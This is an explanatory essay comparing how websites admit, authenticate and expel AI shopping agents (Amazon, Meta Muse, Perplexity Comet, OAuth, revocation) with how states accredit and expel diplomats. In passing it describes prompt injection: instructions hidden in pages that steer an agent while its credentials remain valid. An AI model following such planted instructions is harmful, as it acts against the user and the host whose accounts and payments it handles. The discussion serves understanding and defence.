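# Admitting, credentialing and expelling AI agents on other people's platforms

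## Agents, hosts and permission to enter

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as browsing, buying or calling other software. Companies now offer agents to the public, and the agents do much of their work on websites and services that belong to other companies. Some of those companies never agreed to deal with agents.

Around Christmas 2025, Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business, noticed a flurry of orders from email addresses that read like gibberish and ended in "buyforme.amazon". Burzio does not sell on Amazon. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) reported that Amazon had copied her listings onto its own site and was buying from her shop on behalf of its customers. She did not mind the extra sales until people began to complain because the listings, which an experimental AI tool had written, contained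 mismatches.

The Decoder's *Amazon's AI shopping tool lists products without seller permission* reported that Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature passes a customer's payment and shipping details to an outside shop, and that Amazon apparently enrolled shops automatically and left them to opt out by email. The founder of one children's clothing brand found 4,000 of her products on Amazon, though nobody had asked her. Another seller, Chua, got her products taken down by writing to Amazon, but told Modern Retail (2026) that other small merchants could be in the programme without knowing it.

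Four parties took part in each of those orders. The user is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, here an Amazon customer who wanted stationery. The agent is the software that placed the order. The operator is the company or person that runs the agent, here Amazon. The host is the platform, website or service on which an agent from elsewhere acts, here Burzio's shop. The counterparty is whoever deals with the agent in a transaction. Burzio was both host and counterparty, but on a large marketplace one company owns the site and another sells the goods, and the seller may well respond through its own agent.

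Companies can change roles. Amazon was the operator in Burzio's case, but it acted as a host in September 2026 when it blocked Meta's agent Muse from its marketplace. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse agent from shopping on users' behalf* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes a statement in which Amazon argued that such applications should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate".

### The user's permission and the host's permission

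Meta's agent Muse shows how carefully an operator can protect users. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent runs on its own virtual machine (a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud) and asks the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase. A separate agent called Sentinel has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Users choose which apps Muse connects to and can disconnect them at any time. At checkout, a payment service can generate a single-use card number to hide the user's real card details. The shop has no say in any of these controls, which all belong to the user or Meta.

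Some operators think an agent doesn't need the shop's permission to enter. Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop for its users, holds that an agent inherits its user's permissions, while Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and get the platform's consent (Digital Watch, *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall*). Perplexity's view has some force, because the customer already has an account and could press the same buttons by hand. The law remains unsettled, and in August 2026 a US appeals court lifted a preliminary order that Amazon had won against Comet (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026).

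Whatever the courts decide, the user's permission and the host's permission are separate, and either can exist without the other. A Muse user may have approved a purchase, including the exact price, in a shop that refuses all agents. A shop that welcomes agents may receive an order that no customer approved, because the agent misread an instruction or a thief took control of it. A host that checks only the user's permission has therefore not yet decided whether to admit the agent, and admitting it would not show what the user wanted.

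### How much agent traffic there is

*State of Agentic Traffic* (2026), from HUMAN Security, which sells bot-detection software, measures agent traffic each month on the websites of the firm's customers. In August 2026 that traffic grew 27% over July, and the sites blocked 21.9% of it, up from 17.5% a month earlier. Online shops received 46% of the traffic. Product and search pages accounted for 80% of activity, and checkout and payment for 2.1%. These customers have bought tools for controlling agents, so they probably block more agent traffic than the average website does. The August figures predate Muse, which appeared in September and passed 730,000 downloads within five days, according to Deutscher.

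Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, wrote for the network company Cloudflare that more than 50% of internet traffic is now non-human, and presented this as a threshold for agents. But that traffic includes crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk, and by the same account 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 were for training AI models. Whether bots make most requests also depends on which requests are counted. They made 57.4% of requests for web pages in early June, according to PPC Land's *US sends 53.5% of global bot traffic, Decodo analysis finds*. Their share of all web requests was 35.49% in the third quarter, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which used Cloudflare's data. Neither figure measures how many agents came to a site because a person had sent them.

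### Four questions a host may ask

A host that wants to decide for itself whether to admit an agent may ask who runs the agent, whom it acts for, what it may do, and whether it has behaved well. Knowing the agent's identity does not answer all of these questions.

Burzio's orders show why that fails. The odd email addresses pointed to Amazon as the operator, but they also hid the customers' own addresses, so she knew less than usual about whom the agent served. She couldn't tell from an address whether the customer had agreed to buy this item at this price. The complaints about the listings, which were the evidence on conduct, arrived after she had filled the orders.

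A platform can also know which user an agent acts for without knowing what the user has authorised it to do. Suppose a shop is certain that an agent acts for a longtime customer, but the customer has only told the agent to look up an old order. If the agent then buys a sofa, the shop has identified the customer correctly but accepted an order the customer never authorised.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), who reported on a workshop of researchers, companies and regulators, build the separation into their proposal for agent IDs. Each agent would carry an identifier that works like a licence plate, which means little by itself but which a registry can trace to a legally responsible person. A separate "agent profile" would record what the agent may do, who approved that, the person or company it ultimately serves, and details such as the model inside it. A counterparty could ignore identity,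 check only that an identifier exists, or query particular entries in the profile. People already use identity papers this way, since a bank demands them before opening an account but a shop does not for a cash sale. A host therefore need not ask every visitor all four questions, but it does need to know which question an answer addresses.

Conduct is the hardest of the four to settle in advance. A credential is data, usually with a cryptographic signature, that proves a fact about an agent or a permission it holds. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that proving what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, because the same model can give different outputs to the same input. An outsider can also steer an agent by hiding instructions in text it reads (a prompt injection), and the agent's credentials remain valid while it follows those instructions.

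A good record also helps less with an agent than with a person, because it is unclear whose record it is. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish between the trained model, the agent (the model plus its instructions and tools), each running copy of the agent, and the authority someone has delegated to it. Delegation means passing some of one's own permissions to an agent, or from one agent to another. A year of good behavior under one operator's instructions is rather weak evidence of how a model will behave under someone else's. Thousands of copies may also be running at once, and the host may have dealt with only a few of them.

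### Signatures and certificates

Anyone can type an email address into a form, and any program can claim to be Muse. To rely on such a claim, the host needs evidence that a stranger could not forge, usually a public-key signature. A computer generates two matching numbers, called keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everybody. Only the private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it.

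RSA, an older signature scheme still in wide use, can be shown with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the private key is 7. To sign the message "4", the owner raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The recipient raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the message. If somebody had changed the message to "5", the recipient would still get 4 and would see that the two didn't match. In general, if the public key is *e* and *n* and the private key is *d*, the signature on a message *m* is *s* = *m^d* mod *n*, and the recipient checks that *s^e* mod *n* equals *m* ("mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*). Anyone who can split 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private key, so real keys use numbers of around 600 digits or more, which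 nobody is known to have split.

A valid signature proves that the signer held the private key and that the message arrived unchanged. It does not prove that the message is new, because an eavesdropper could copy a signed order and send it again. To prevent this, signers normally add the time and a number they use only once. The signature also does not show whose key it is.

The host needs a certificate for that, which is a short file containing a name, a public key and an expiry date, signed by an issuer that vouches for the contents. A shop that has never dealt with Meta can check a certificate for Meta's key as long as it already trusts the issuer. This mostly shifts the problem to the issuer, since the certificate is only as reliable as the issuer's own checks. Otsuka and colleagues describe short-lived certificates that identify one running program on one machine. These prove that a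 trusted program is at the other end of the connection, but not what it will do next.

### Tokens and OAuth

Services use certificates mostly to identify who runs an agent, and access tokens to control what it may do. An access token is a piece of data that a service accepts as proof of permission, much as a hotel door accepts a key card. The simplest kind works for whoever holds it, so a thief can use a stolen token until somebody cancels it.

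OAuth is the common method for issuing tokens to software that acts for a person. It grants limited access without revealing the person's password to the software's operator. Suppose a user wants an agent to read past orders at a shop that supports OAuth. The operator normally registers with the shop beforehand. The operator sends the user to the shop's own sign-in page, where the user enters the password and sees that the agent is asking only to read orders. If the user agrees, the shop gives the operator a one-time code, which the operator exchanges for a token. The agent attaches the token to every request, and the shop checks that the request falls within the permission, so an attempt to buy something fails.

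OAuth records permission from both the user and the host. The user approves the request, and the host decides which operators to register and what their tokens allow. An agent that works through an ordinary browser skips this process. Muse can use a password that its user has typed into its browser. Meta stores the password securely, where the agent can't see it. To a shop, this may look like a customer signing in. Any limits on the agent are then up to Meta and the user, because the shop has given the agent no separate permission that it could narrow or withdraw.

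OAuth works well when a user delegates to a single agent, but Otsuka and colleagues found that it has no way to follow longer chains, in which one agent passes work to a second and the second passes it to a third.

### Expiry, revocation and expulsion

Most credentials expire at a set time without anyone having to act. Revocation is the technical act of making a credential or permission invalid before then. It is harder than it sounds, because a signed token still passes the signature check after its issuer revokes it. The service must either ask the issuer each time whether the token is still valid or check it against a distributed list of revoked tokens. If an issuer revokes a one-hour token after ten minutes, a service that does neither will keep accepting it for another fifty minutes.

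Revocation is also imprecise when agents share a credential, because cancelling it to stop one agent stops the others as well. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, which are long passwords for software that several programs use together.

Expulsion is the host's decision to end an agent's or an operator's admission. It often accompanies revocation, but either can happen without the other. A user who disconnects an app revokes a permission without expelling anyone, as does an operator that replaces a leaked key. Conversely, a host can announce that an agent is no longer welcome while the agent's tokens still work at a partner's service. If the agent logged in with a customer's password, the only credential to revoke may be the customer's own. A host that expels an agent needs reasons and a procedure for deciding, and to keep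 the agent out, it must also make sure that access is revoked everywhere the agent could otherwise get in.

States have long accepted or refused foreign envoys, checked their papers, and sent some of them home. A host could try to do the same with agents through accreditation, a decision to accept an agent for stated purposes that stands until the host withdraws it. It is less clear that this would work, because an envoy is one person sent by one government, whereas an operator can copy an agent at will. Other agents and services may also depend on the agent by the time the host wants to remove it.

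## How states admit, accredit and expel envoys

Governments have protected one another's envoys since at least the time of the ancient Greek cities. Most of the modern rules are in the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which had 193 parties in July 2024, according to *Privileges and Immunities of Foreign Officials and Diplomatic and Consular Premises*, a draft restatement of US law. The sending state appoints an envoy and the receiving state hosts them. Nearly every government does both. In *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, an introduction to the treaty for the United Nations, Denza argues that this dual role explains much of the treaty's success, because a government that mistreats foreign envoys puts its own envoys abroad at risk.

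### Consent to the embassy and the ambassador

Under Article 2 of the Convention, states establish diplomatic relations and permanent embassies by mutual consent, so no state has a right to an embassy in another's capital. Article 4 also requires the sending state to obtain agrément, the receiving state's prior consent to a proposed head of mission. The receiving state may refuse without giving reasons.

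Governments normally ask in private for consent to a proposed ambassador, and a government that objects often doesn't answer. In 2015 Israel announced that Dani Dayan, who had chaired the main organisation of Israeli settlers in the West Bank, would be its ambassador to Brazil. Brazil never gave its consent, and in 2016 Israel made him consul general in New York instead. In 2025 Brazil left Israel's request for another candidate, Gali Dagan, unanswered. Israel withdrew the request and downgraded relations. Both times Brazil kept the candidate out without stating an objection that Israel could dispute. Such a refusal may still leave the two governments dealing with each other through more junior officials.

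### Staff, numbers and credentials

The receiving state has less say over the rest of the embassy's staff. Article 7 lets the sending state choose them freely, with a few exceptions such as military attachés, whose names the receiving state may ask to approve in advance. Article 10 requires the sending state to notify the foreign ministry of each appointment, arrival and final departure, including those of family members, so the ministry knows who in the country may claim diplomatic protection.

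In the United States, the State Department treats a diplomatic visa as provisional acceptance of an appointment. It confirms acceptance by issuing an identity card with a contact number for the department, so a police officer who doubts the card can check it. US courts treat the department's decision on who is a diplomat as final. *Privileges and Immunities* explains that the courts also reject a claim to diplomatic immunity under the Convention unless the sending state has notified the United States of the appointment and the United States has accepted it.

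If the two governments have not agreed on the size of an embassy, Article 11 lets the receiving state hold the embassy to a size it considers reasonable and normal, given local conditions and the embassy's needs. The receiving state may also refuse a whole category of officials, provided that it does not discriminate between states.

A new ambassador brings a letter of credence, in which one head of state asks another to trust what the ambassador says on the sender's behalf. Under Article 13 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the ambassador takes up the post either after presenting this letter or after reporting arrival and giving the foreign ministry a true copy, depending on local practice. The ministry learns little from the letter, since it has already approved the ambassador by name. It could also telephone the sending government if it suspected a forgery.

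The letter establishes who sent the ambassador and whom the ambassador speaks for, but it does not give the ambassador unlimited authority. To sign a treaty that binds the sending state, an ambassador generally needs a separate document for that treaty, known as full powers. Diplomats have thus long separated the question of whom an envoy acts for from the question of what the envoy may do, and a host may ask both about an AI agent.

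### Consuls and the exequatur

Consuls help their country's citizens abroad, issue passports and visas, and promote trade. A separate treaty, the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations of 1963, covers them. Article 12 requires the head of a consular post to have an exequatur, the receiving state's authorisation to do the job, which that state may refuse without giving reasons. Each consulate serves a district that the receiving state has approved, and a consul needs further consent under Article 6 to act outside it.

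Under Article 23, the receiving state can withdraw the exequatur, but it must first tell the sending state that the consul is unacceptable and allow a reasonable time for it to recall the consul or end the consul's functions. Once the exequatur is withdrawn, the consul can no longer act as consul.

A consul is also much easier to hold to account than a diplomat. Consuls are immune from the courts only for official acts, with some exceptions even there, and the police may arrest a consul for a grave crime if a judicial authority so decides. Accrediting an AI agent for stated purposes would be more like issuing a consul's exequatur than receiving an ambassador, because the host would permit particular work and give up few of its other powers.

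### How immunity closes the courts

Article 41 of the 1961 Convention requires diplomats to obey local law and forbids them to interfere in the receiving state's internal affairs. But the receiving state can do very little to enforce these duties, because Articles 29 and 31 bar it from arresting or prosecuting a diplomat, however serious the crime. Private citizens can sue a diplomat only in a few kinds of case, such as disputes over private land, inheritances and outside business.

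Gathering evidence is difficult too. The police may not enter an embassy without the consent of its head, and customs officers may not open the diplomatic bag in which the embassy sends its official papers and equipment. Denza explains that under the older custom, a receiving state could challenge a bag it suspected, and the sending state then had to take it back unopened or let officials of both governments inspect it. The 1961 conference ended the receiving state's option to challenge a bag.

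The immunity exists so that a government cannot use its police and courts to pressure foreign representatives. It belongs to the sending state, which alone can waive it. The State Department asks for a waiver whenever a prosecutor advises that immunity is the only obstacle to charges. If the sending state refuses and the crime is serious, the department's policy is to require the diplomat to leave. Georgia waived immunity in 1997 after one of its diplomats killed a teenager in a car crash in Washington, and the diplomat went to prison. A US court noted the following year, in *Knab v. Republic of Georgia*, that a waiver for criminal proceedings doesn't necessarily permit a civil suit.

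### Persona non grata

Because diplomats are usually immune from the receiving state's courts, expulsion is that state's main remedy. Under Article 9 it may notify the sending state, "at any time and without having to explain its decision", that a diplomat is persona non grata, an unwelcome person. It may do so even before the diplomat arrives. Staff without diplomatic rank are instead declared "not acceptable", with the same effect. The sending state must then recall the person or end their work at the embassy. If it refuses, or fails to act within a reasonable period, the receiving state may stop recognising them as a member of the mission.

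The notice can be very short. Ethiopian News Agency's *Ethiopia Declares Egyptian Diplomat Persona Non Grata, Orders Departure Within 48 Hours* (2026) quotes one in which the Ethiopian foreign ministry names the diplomat, refers to the Vienna Convention and says that it expects him to leave within 48 hours, but gives no reason. The ministry ends with the usual courtesy, renewing to the Egyptian embassy "the assurances of its highest consideration", because the embassy stays open and the two governments still have business to do.

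The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, explained in 1980 why a receiving state need not give its reasons. In November 1979 militants had seized the US embassy in Tehran and taken its staff hostage, and Iran's government had endorsed the seizure. Iran did not appear in court, but in letters its foreign minister accused the United States of 25 years of interference and crimes in Iran. Others called the embassy a centre of espionage.

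In *Diplomatic and Consular Staff* (1980), the International Court of Justice found that Iran had offered no evidence on which to judge its allegations of US spying and interference. The Court added that even proof would not have justified seizing the embassy, because diplomatic law already provides a defence against such abuses. The receiving state can expel individual envoys by declaring them persona non grata, and if the abuses become serious it can break off relations and close the embassy. Iran had done neither before the seizure.

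The judges described these rules as "a self-contained régime" that grants privileges to envoys and specifies what a host may do about envoys who abuse those privileges. The rules allow limited action in emergencies, such as briefly arresting a diplomat caught committing an assault in order to prevent the crime. But a state with a grievance may not invent harsher remedies of its own.

States can expel diplomats without giving reasons because abuse can be hard to prove. Under Article 3, a diplomat's proper functions include finding out by lawful means what is happening in the receiving state. The court observed that it may be hard in practice to say exactly where this ends and espionage begins, or to prove abuse in every case. Article 9 lets the receiving state act on suspicion. A government that had to prove its case might also have to reveal how it had learned of the spying. These arguments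 are specific to diplomacy, and a company that bans a customer or an agent may well owe more explanation.

In *Case Concerning United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff in Tehran* (1980), the International Court of Justice ordered Iran to release the hostages immediately and to hand over the embassy to a protecting power, a third state that looks after another's interests. It also forbade Iran to keep any of the staff for trial or as witnesses. Iran did not free the last hostages until January 1981. Denza credits the judgment with helping the United States keep international support and secure their release, which Algeria brokered.

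### Time to leave

The judges called the receiving state's remedies "entirely efficacious". They reasoned that a diplomat whom the sending state fails to recall will soon lose immunity, and so will leave in his or her own interest. But Article 39 preserves immunity until the diplomat leaves or a reasonable period for leaving runs out. The United States usually allows 30 days at the normal end of a posting. For expulsions it typically sets a specific deadline, as other governments do. Ethiopia gave expelled diplomats two days in 2026, and Britain and Russia gave them a week in 2018.

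A diplomat who stays past the deadline becomes an ordinary foreigner, whom the police can arrest. In 1988 a US court held that a former diplomat who had not left within a reasonable time had no immunity. Former diplomats keep immunity only for their official acts. Other US courts have found that this does not cover mistreating a domestic worker, so a diplomat who was safe from such a lawsuit while in office can face one afterwards.

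Expulsion removes people reliably, but it often lets them escape punishment. In 1984 somebody inside the Libyan mission in London shot and killed a policewoman. Britain broke off diplomatic relations, and everyone in the building, including the shooter, left the country under diplomatic immunity. Denza reports that the case alarmed critics of the Convention during the 1980s. Governments still kept the rules almost unchanged because they want the same protection for their own staff abroad.

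### Retaliation

In March 2018, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer and double agent for Britain, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. DW's *Russian spy poisoning* recounts that Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats and Russia responded by expelling 23 British ones, giving them the same one week to leave. Russian diplomats call this kind of matching response a "mirror answer", according to ABC News' *Russia-UK expulsions have targeted scores over past decades*.

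Britain's allies then expelled Russian diplomats too. The United States expelled 60 Russians and closed the Russian consulate in Seattle. Ukraine expelled 13, and Canada, France, Germany and Poland expelled four each, according to Fox News' *List of countries expelling Russian diplomats*. Russia retaliated country by country. Al Jazeera's *Skripal case diplomatic expulsions in numbers* counted 342 expelled diplomats in all, 189 expelled by Russia, leaving 153 expelled by other countries. Russia's total was probably higher because, besides matching Britain's expulsions, it gave Britain a month to cut its staff in Moscow to the number that Russia had in Britain, as Scroll.in's *Russia expels diplomats from 23 countries* reported.

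*Diplomats ousted* (MPR News, 2018) reports that almost all the countries that expelled Russians said publicly they were removing intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. They did not have to prove it, or connect any of those expelled to the poisoning. Prime Minister Theresa May said Britain's expulsions would damage Russian intelligence work for years. James Nixey, an analyst of Russia, saw "no actual deterrence" in the allied measures. Both could be right, because losing trained officers can disrupt a spy network without changing its government's policy.

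Some expulsions have little to do with the person who leaves. In July 2026 Romania shot down three drones in three days that it said were Russian. It summoned the Russian ambassador, showed him fragments of one drone, and gave an embassy employee five days to leave. Xinhua's *Romania expels Russian diplomatic after drone incursions* (2026) mentions no misconduct by the employee. A month later Russia expelled a Romanian embassy employee in Moscow and called the July decision "unfounded", according to Xinhua's *Russia declares Romanian embassy staff member persona non grata* (2026). After a drone hit a Romanian apartment building in May, Romania had already closed a Russian consulate and expelled its consul general, and Russia had done the same to a Romanian consulate in St. Petersburg.

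Retaliation limits how freely governments expel diplomats, since a government that expels ten can expect to lose about ten of its own. *Egypt and Ethiopia expel diplomats under 48-hour deadline* (Khaled, 2026) reports that the two countries expelled each other's diplomats in October 2026 under the same 48-hour deadline. The restraint is weaker when one side has less to lose. Denza gives an example from the 1961 conference, where perhaps the most bitter dispute was over embassy radio transmitters. Only technologically advanced states operated transmitters, so the other states expected to bear the risks without the benefit. Those states wanted each receiving state to have a say in how embassies used transmitters, and the conference had to find a compromise.

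### Replacing the people a host expels

Declaring an envoy persona non grata removes the envoy but does not abolish the post, so the sending state can appoint a successor, who may have the same instructions and may also be a spy. After the 2018 expulsions, a US official said that Russia could still apply to fill the vacant posts at its embassy and that the United States would consider each application separately.

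To stop replacements, the receiving state must also limit the size of the embassy or refuse the newcomers. When Canada expelled four Russian diplomats in 2018, it also refused three applications for additional Russian staff. Russia's demand that Britain match its staff numbers had a similar purpose. Britain had gone further in 1971, when it expelled more than 100 Soviet officials and capped the number at those who remained. It announced that the cap would fall by one whenever it had to remove another official for spying, so Moscow could not fill the post again.

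Such a cap works because the receiving state can count the people. It can also stop an expelled diplomat from returning under another name, since the person's face and fingerprints are the same.

### Envoys to the United Nations in New York

A host state can refuse an ambassador because the ambassador comes to deal with that state. Governments' representatives to the United Nations in New York come to deal with the UN, which the United States hosts. They need no American approval (agrément), and they present their credentials to the UN Secretary-General.

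The 1947 Headquarters Agreement between the United Nations and the United States bars American authorities from obstructing the travel of member states' representatives to and from the UN headquarters. It requires the United States to issue any visas they need free of charge and as quickly as possible. These rules apply regardless of relations between the United States and the representatives' governments. The agreement also covers other people the UN invites on official business.

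The United States and the UN have disagreed for decades about whether security is an exception. When Congress authorised the agreement, it declared that nothing in it would weaken the country's right to protect its security. Stavropoulos (1953), the UN's senior lawyer, set out the opposing view in *Status of Headquarters*, a memo to the Secretary-General. He accepted that the United States could confine some visitors to the headquarters and its surroundings, but said the UN could not accept a right to keep them out on security grounds. He argued that a host that could unilaterally revoke its promise to admit them could revoke any other promise in the agreement in the same way.

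The United States has refused visas anyway. In 1988 it denied one to Yasser Arafat, the leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization, and the General Assembly moved its debate on Palestine to Geneva so that he could speak. In September 2026 it denied visas to a high-level Palestinian delegation for the second year running. Associated Press' *Trump administration again denies visas for Palestinian delegation* (2026) reported that the State Department cited the Palestinian Authority's legal action against Israel in international courts and its payments to prisoners' families. The department was objecting to the Authority's policies, and its quoted statement did not accuse individual delegates of planning anything dangerous in New York. Palestinian diplomats who already had UN accreditation could still attend.

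Iran was treated differently that month. Its president was due to attend the General Assembly, even though American and Israeli strikes on Iran had begun a war in February. AFP reported in *US refuses visas for Iran UN delegation members* (2026) that, according to Iranian state media, the United States had refused visas to members of the delegation, including the president's communications team. If this is accurate, the United States accepted that it should admit Iran's chief representative but still made the delegation's work harder.

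The United States can also expel staff of UN missions, though the agreement gives it less freedom than Article 9 does. It may not make representatives leave because of what they do in their official capacity, but it may do so if they abuse their residence through activities outside that capacity. Of the 60 Russians it expelled in 2018, 12 worked at Russia's UN mission, and US officials accused them of "covert activities", according to Meduza's *Responding to the Skripal poisoning, the West announces more expulsions* (2018).

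The agreement provides for arbitration, and a UN committee on relations with the host country discusses complaints. The committee's topics include entry visas (United Nations, 2023). Neither process is much use to a delegate whose meeting starts next week. The United States controls the border, so in practice its refusal stands until after the meeting, even if it breaches the agreement.

### What each rule relies on

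The treaties assume several practical conditions. An embassy's staff is small enough for a foreign ministry to consider each member by name, and each member is a person whose identity the ministry can check. A known government sends them and usually has something to lose if it behaves badly. The receiving state controls who crosses its border. The table shows which of these conditions matters most to each rule.

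| Rule | What the host can do or must do | What the rule relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual consent (Article 2) | Decline relations, or break them off and close the embassy | Reciprocity: both governments want representation and lose it together |
| Agrément (Article 4) | Refuse a proposed ambassador without giving reasons | Few envoys: there is normally one ambassador to consider at a time |
| Notification of staff (Article 10) | Keep a list of everyone who may claim protection | Verifiable persons: each name belongs to one human being |
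| Limits on size (Article 11) | Cap the staff and prevent replacements | Few envoys and verifiable persons: the host can count them |
| Credentials (Article 13) | Confirm for whom the ambassador speaks | An identifiable sender: the host can ask the government that signed the letter |
| Exequatur (1963 Convention, Article 12) | License a consul for set functions, and later withdraw the licence | An identifiable sender, and control of the territory where the consul works |
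| Respect for local law (Article 41) | Expect obedience, but seldom prosecute | An identifiable sender that can discipline the envoy or waive immunity, and reciprocity |
| Persona non grata (Article 9) | Require a recall at any time without explanation | An identifiable sender to recall the envoy, border control to prevent a return, and reciprocity to discourage overuse |
| Time to leave (Article 39) | Protect the envoy until the deadline, then treat the envoy as an ordinary foreigner | Reciprocity before the deadline, and control of the territory after it |
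| Access to the UN (Headquarters Agreement) | Admit representatives whom the host did not choose | The host's willingness to open a border that it controls |

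## When a host may refuse an agent and when it must admit one

National laws determine whether a website may refuse an AI agent and what it can do about one that comes anyway. Legislators wrote most of these laws for other purposes, such as punishing hackers or opening banks to competition. Websites have no equivalent of the treaty that lets a government refuse a proposed ambassador without giving a reason. In the United States, the leading case is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity.

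### How Amazon and Perplexity fell out

The dispute began in November 2024, when Amazon discovered that an older Perplexity product, the "Buy with Pro" feature for paying subscribers, was placing orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity itself managed. Amazon (2025) later complained in a letter to Perplexity that this violated its Prime membership terms and could make it hard for customers to return their purchases. According to Amazon's account in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Perplexity agreed to stop until the two companies had settled terms, then broke the agreement.

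In August 2025, Amazon detected the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, called the Assistant, in its store. The Assistant shopped from the customer's own account, and Amazon wanted it to identify itself. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that Perplexity declined to use a distinctive user-agent string (a line of text that identifies the browser with each request), which would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon's technical blocks failed, and on 31 October it sent Perplexity a formal demand to stop.

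Amazon sued four days later, calling Perplexity an intruder whose "trespass involves code rather than a lockpick", according to MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025). It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. To win under the CFAA, a company must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or exceeded its authorisation, obtained information by doing so, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The CFAA is also a criminal law, so a broad reading of "access" in a civil suit can expose people to prosecution.

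### The case for each side

Amazon's best argument is that a customer can't accept risks on Amazon's behalf. An agent signed in to an account with a saved card can follow malicious instructions hidden in a product page, and a shop that can't tell agents from people can't watch for this or limit the damage. The shop also handles the complaint when an agent orders the wrong thing. When it later requested a rehearing, Amazon defended website owners' ability to set the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents may enter their secure systems" (quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' trade group, filed a brief supporting Amazon.

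Perplexity replied that customers' login details stay on their own machines and that people have a right to choose their own assistants. "But Amazon doesn't care, they're more interested in serving you ads," it said (Sriram and Nair, 2025). On appeal it added that Amazon was stifling competition to promote its own AI tools (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon earns money when shoppers click on sponsored results, which an agent looking for the cheapest kettle may ignore. Amazon's security worries could still be real, but its commercial motive is a reason to ask for evidence of them.

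Civil-liberties groups were concerned about people other than shoppers. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, backed Perplexity in their *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). The Knight Institute says that journalists and researchers study platforms with browser extensions and other automated tools, often through accounts that users have voluntarily opened to them. If a platform could make such work a computer crime by objecting to it, it could stop investigations of itself. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supported a second brief for Perplexity, EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The groups' worry about journalism is a strong objection to using an anti-hacking law, but a weaker one to a shop merely declining to serve an agent.

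### The March injunction and *Power Ventures*

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which applies while the lawsuit continues. It barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. Chesney treated the customer's permission and Amazon's authorisation as separate legal requirements, and found that Perplexity's Comet browser lacked Amazon's authorisation even though it had the customer's permission. She relied on the earlier case *Facebook v. Power Ventures* to conclude that Amazon's written demand had ended any right of access Perplexity could claim through its users, as PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* reported.

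Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's social-network accounts in one place. In 2008 it invited its users to promote it to their Facebook friends, and with their permission its software caused Facebook to send the messages. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power switched to other addresses. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Power had broken the CFAA by continuing after the letter. The judges compared Power to a man whose friend has lent him the key to a safe-deposit box. If the bank throws him out for bringing a shotgun, his friend's permission to open the box doesn't entitle him to come back in.

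Under that reasoning, a host could have made an operator's next visit unlawful just by sending a letter, whatever the operator's users wanted. That is close to the power a state has over envoys. But Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit paused Chesney's order before it took effect. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy," according to Stockopedia. He said that one could see the user as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers itself.

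### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

In the end the court looked at how Comet works. Suppose a user asks the Assistant to find a kettle on Amazon. The browser on the user's laptop requests a page from Amazon, which sends it to the laptop. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which return an instruction, such as a click. The browser carries it out, sending another request from the laptop to Amazon. Perplexity's servers direct the browser but never exchange data directly with Amazon's.

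On 4 August 2026 the court lifted the injunction because it thought Amazon was unlikely to win. The judges reasoned that to "access" a computer is to enter it, and that the user had done so with the Assistant's help. They also reasoned that the Assistant could not be the intruder, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the Assistant was a tool, "however advanced" it might be. The California claim failed for the same reason.

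The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had broken the law by accessing Amazon, its customers might have been guilty of helping. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes the court's view that Amazon's reading of the law was "far afield from the statute's purpose" of preventing hacking.

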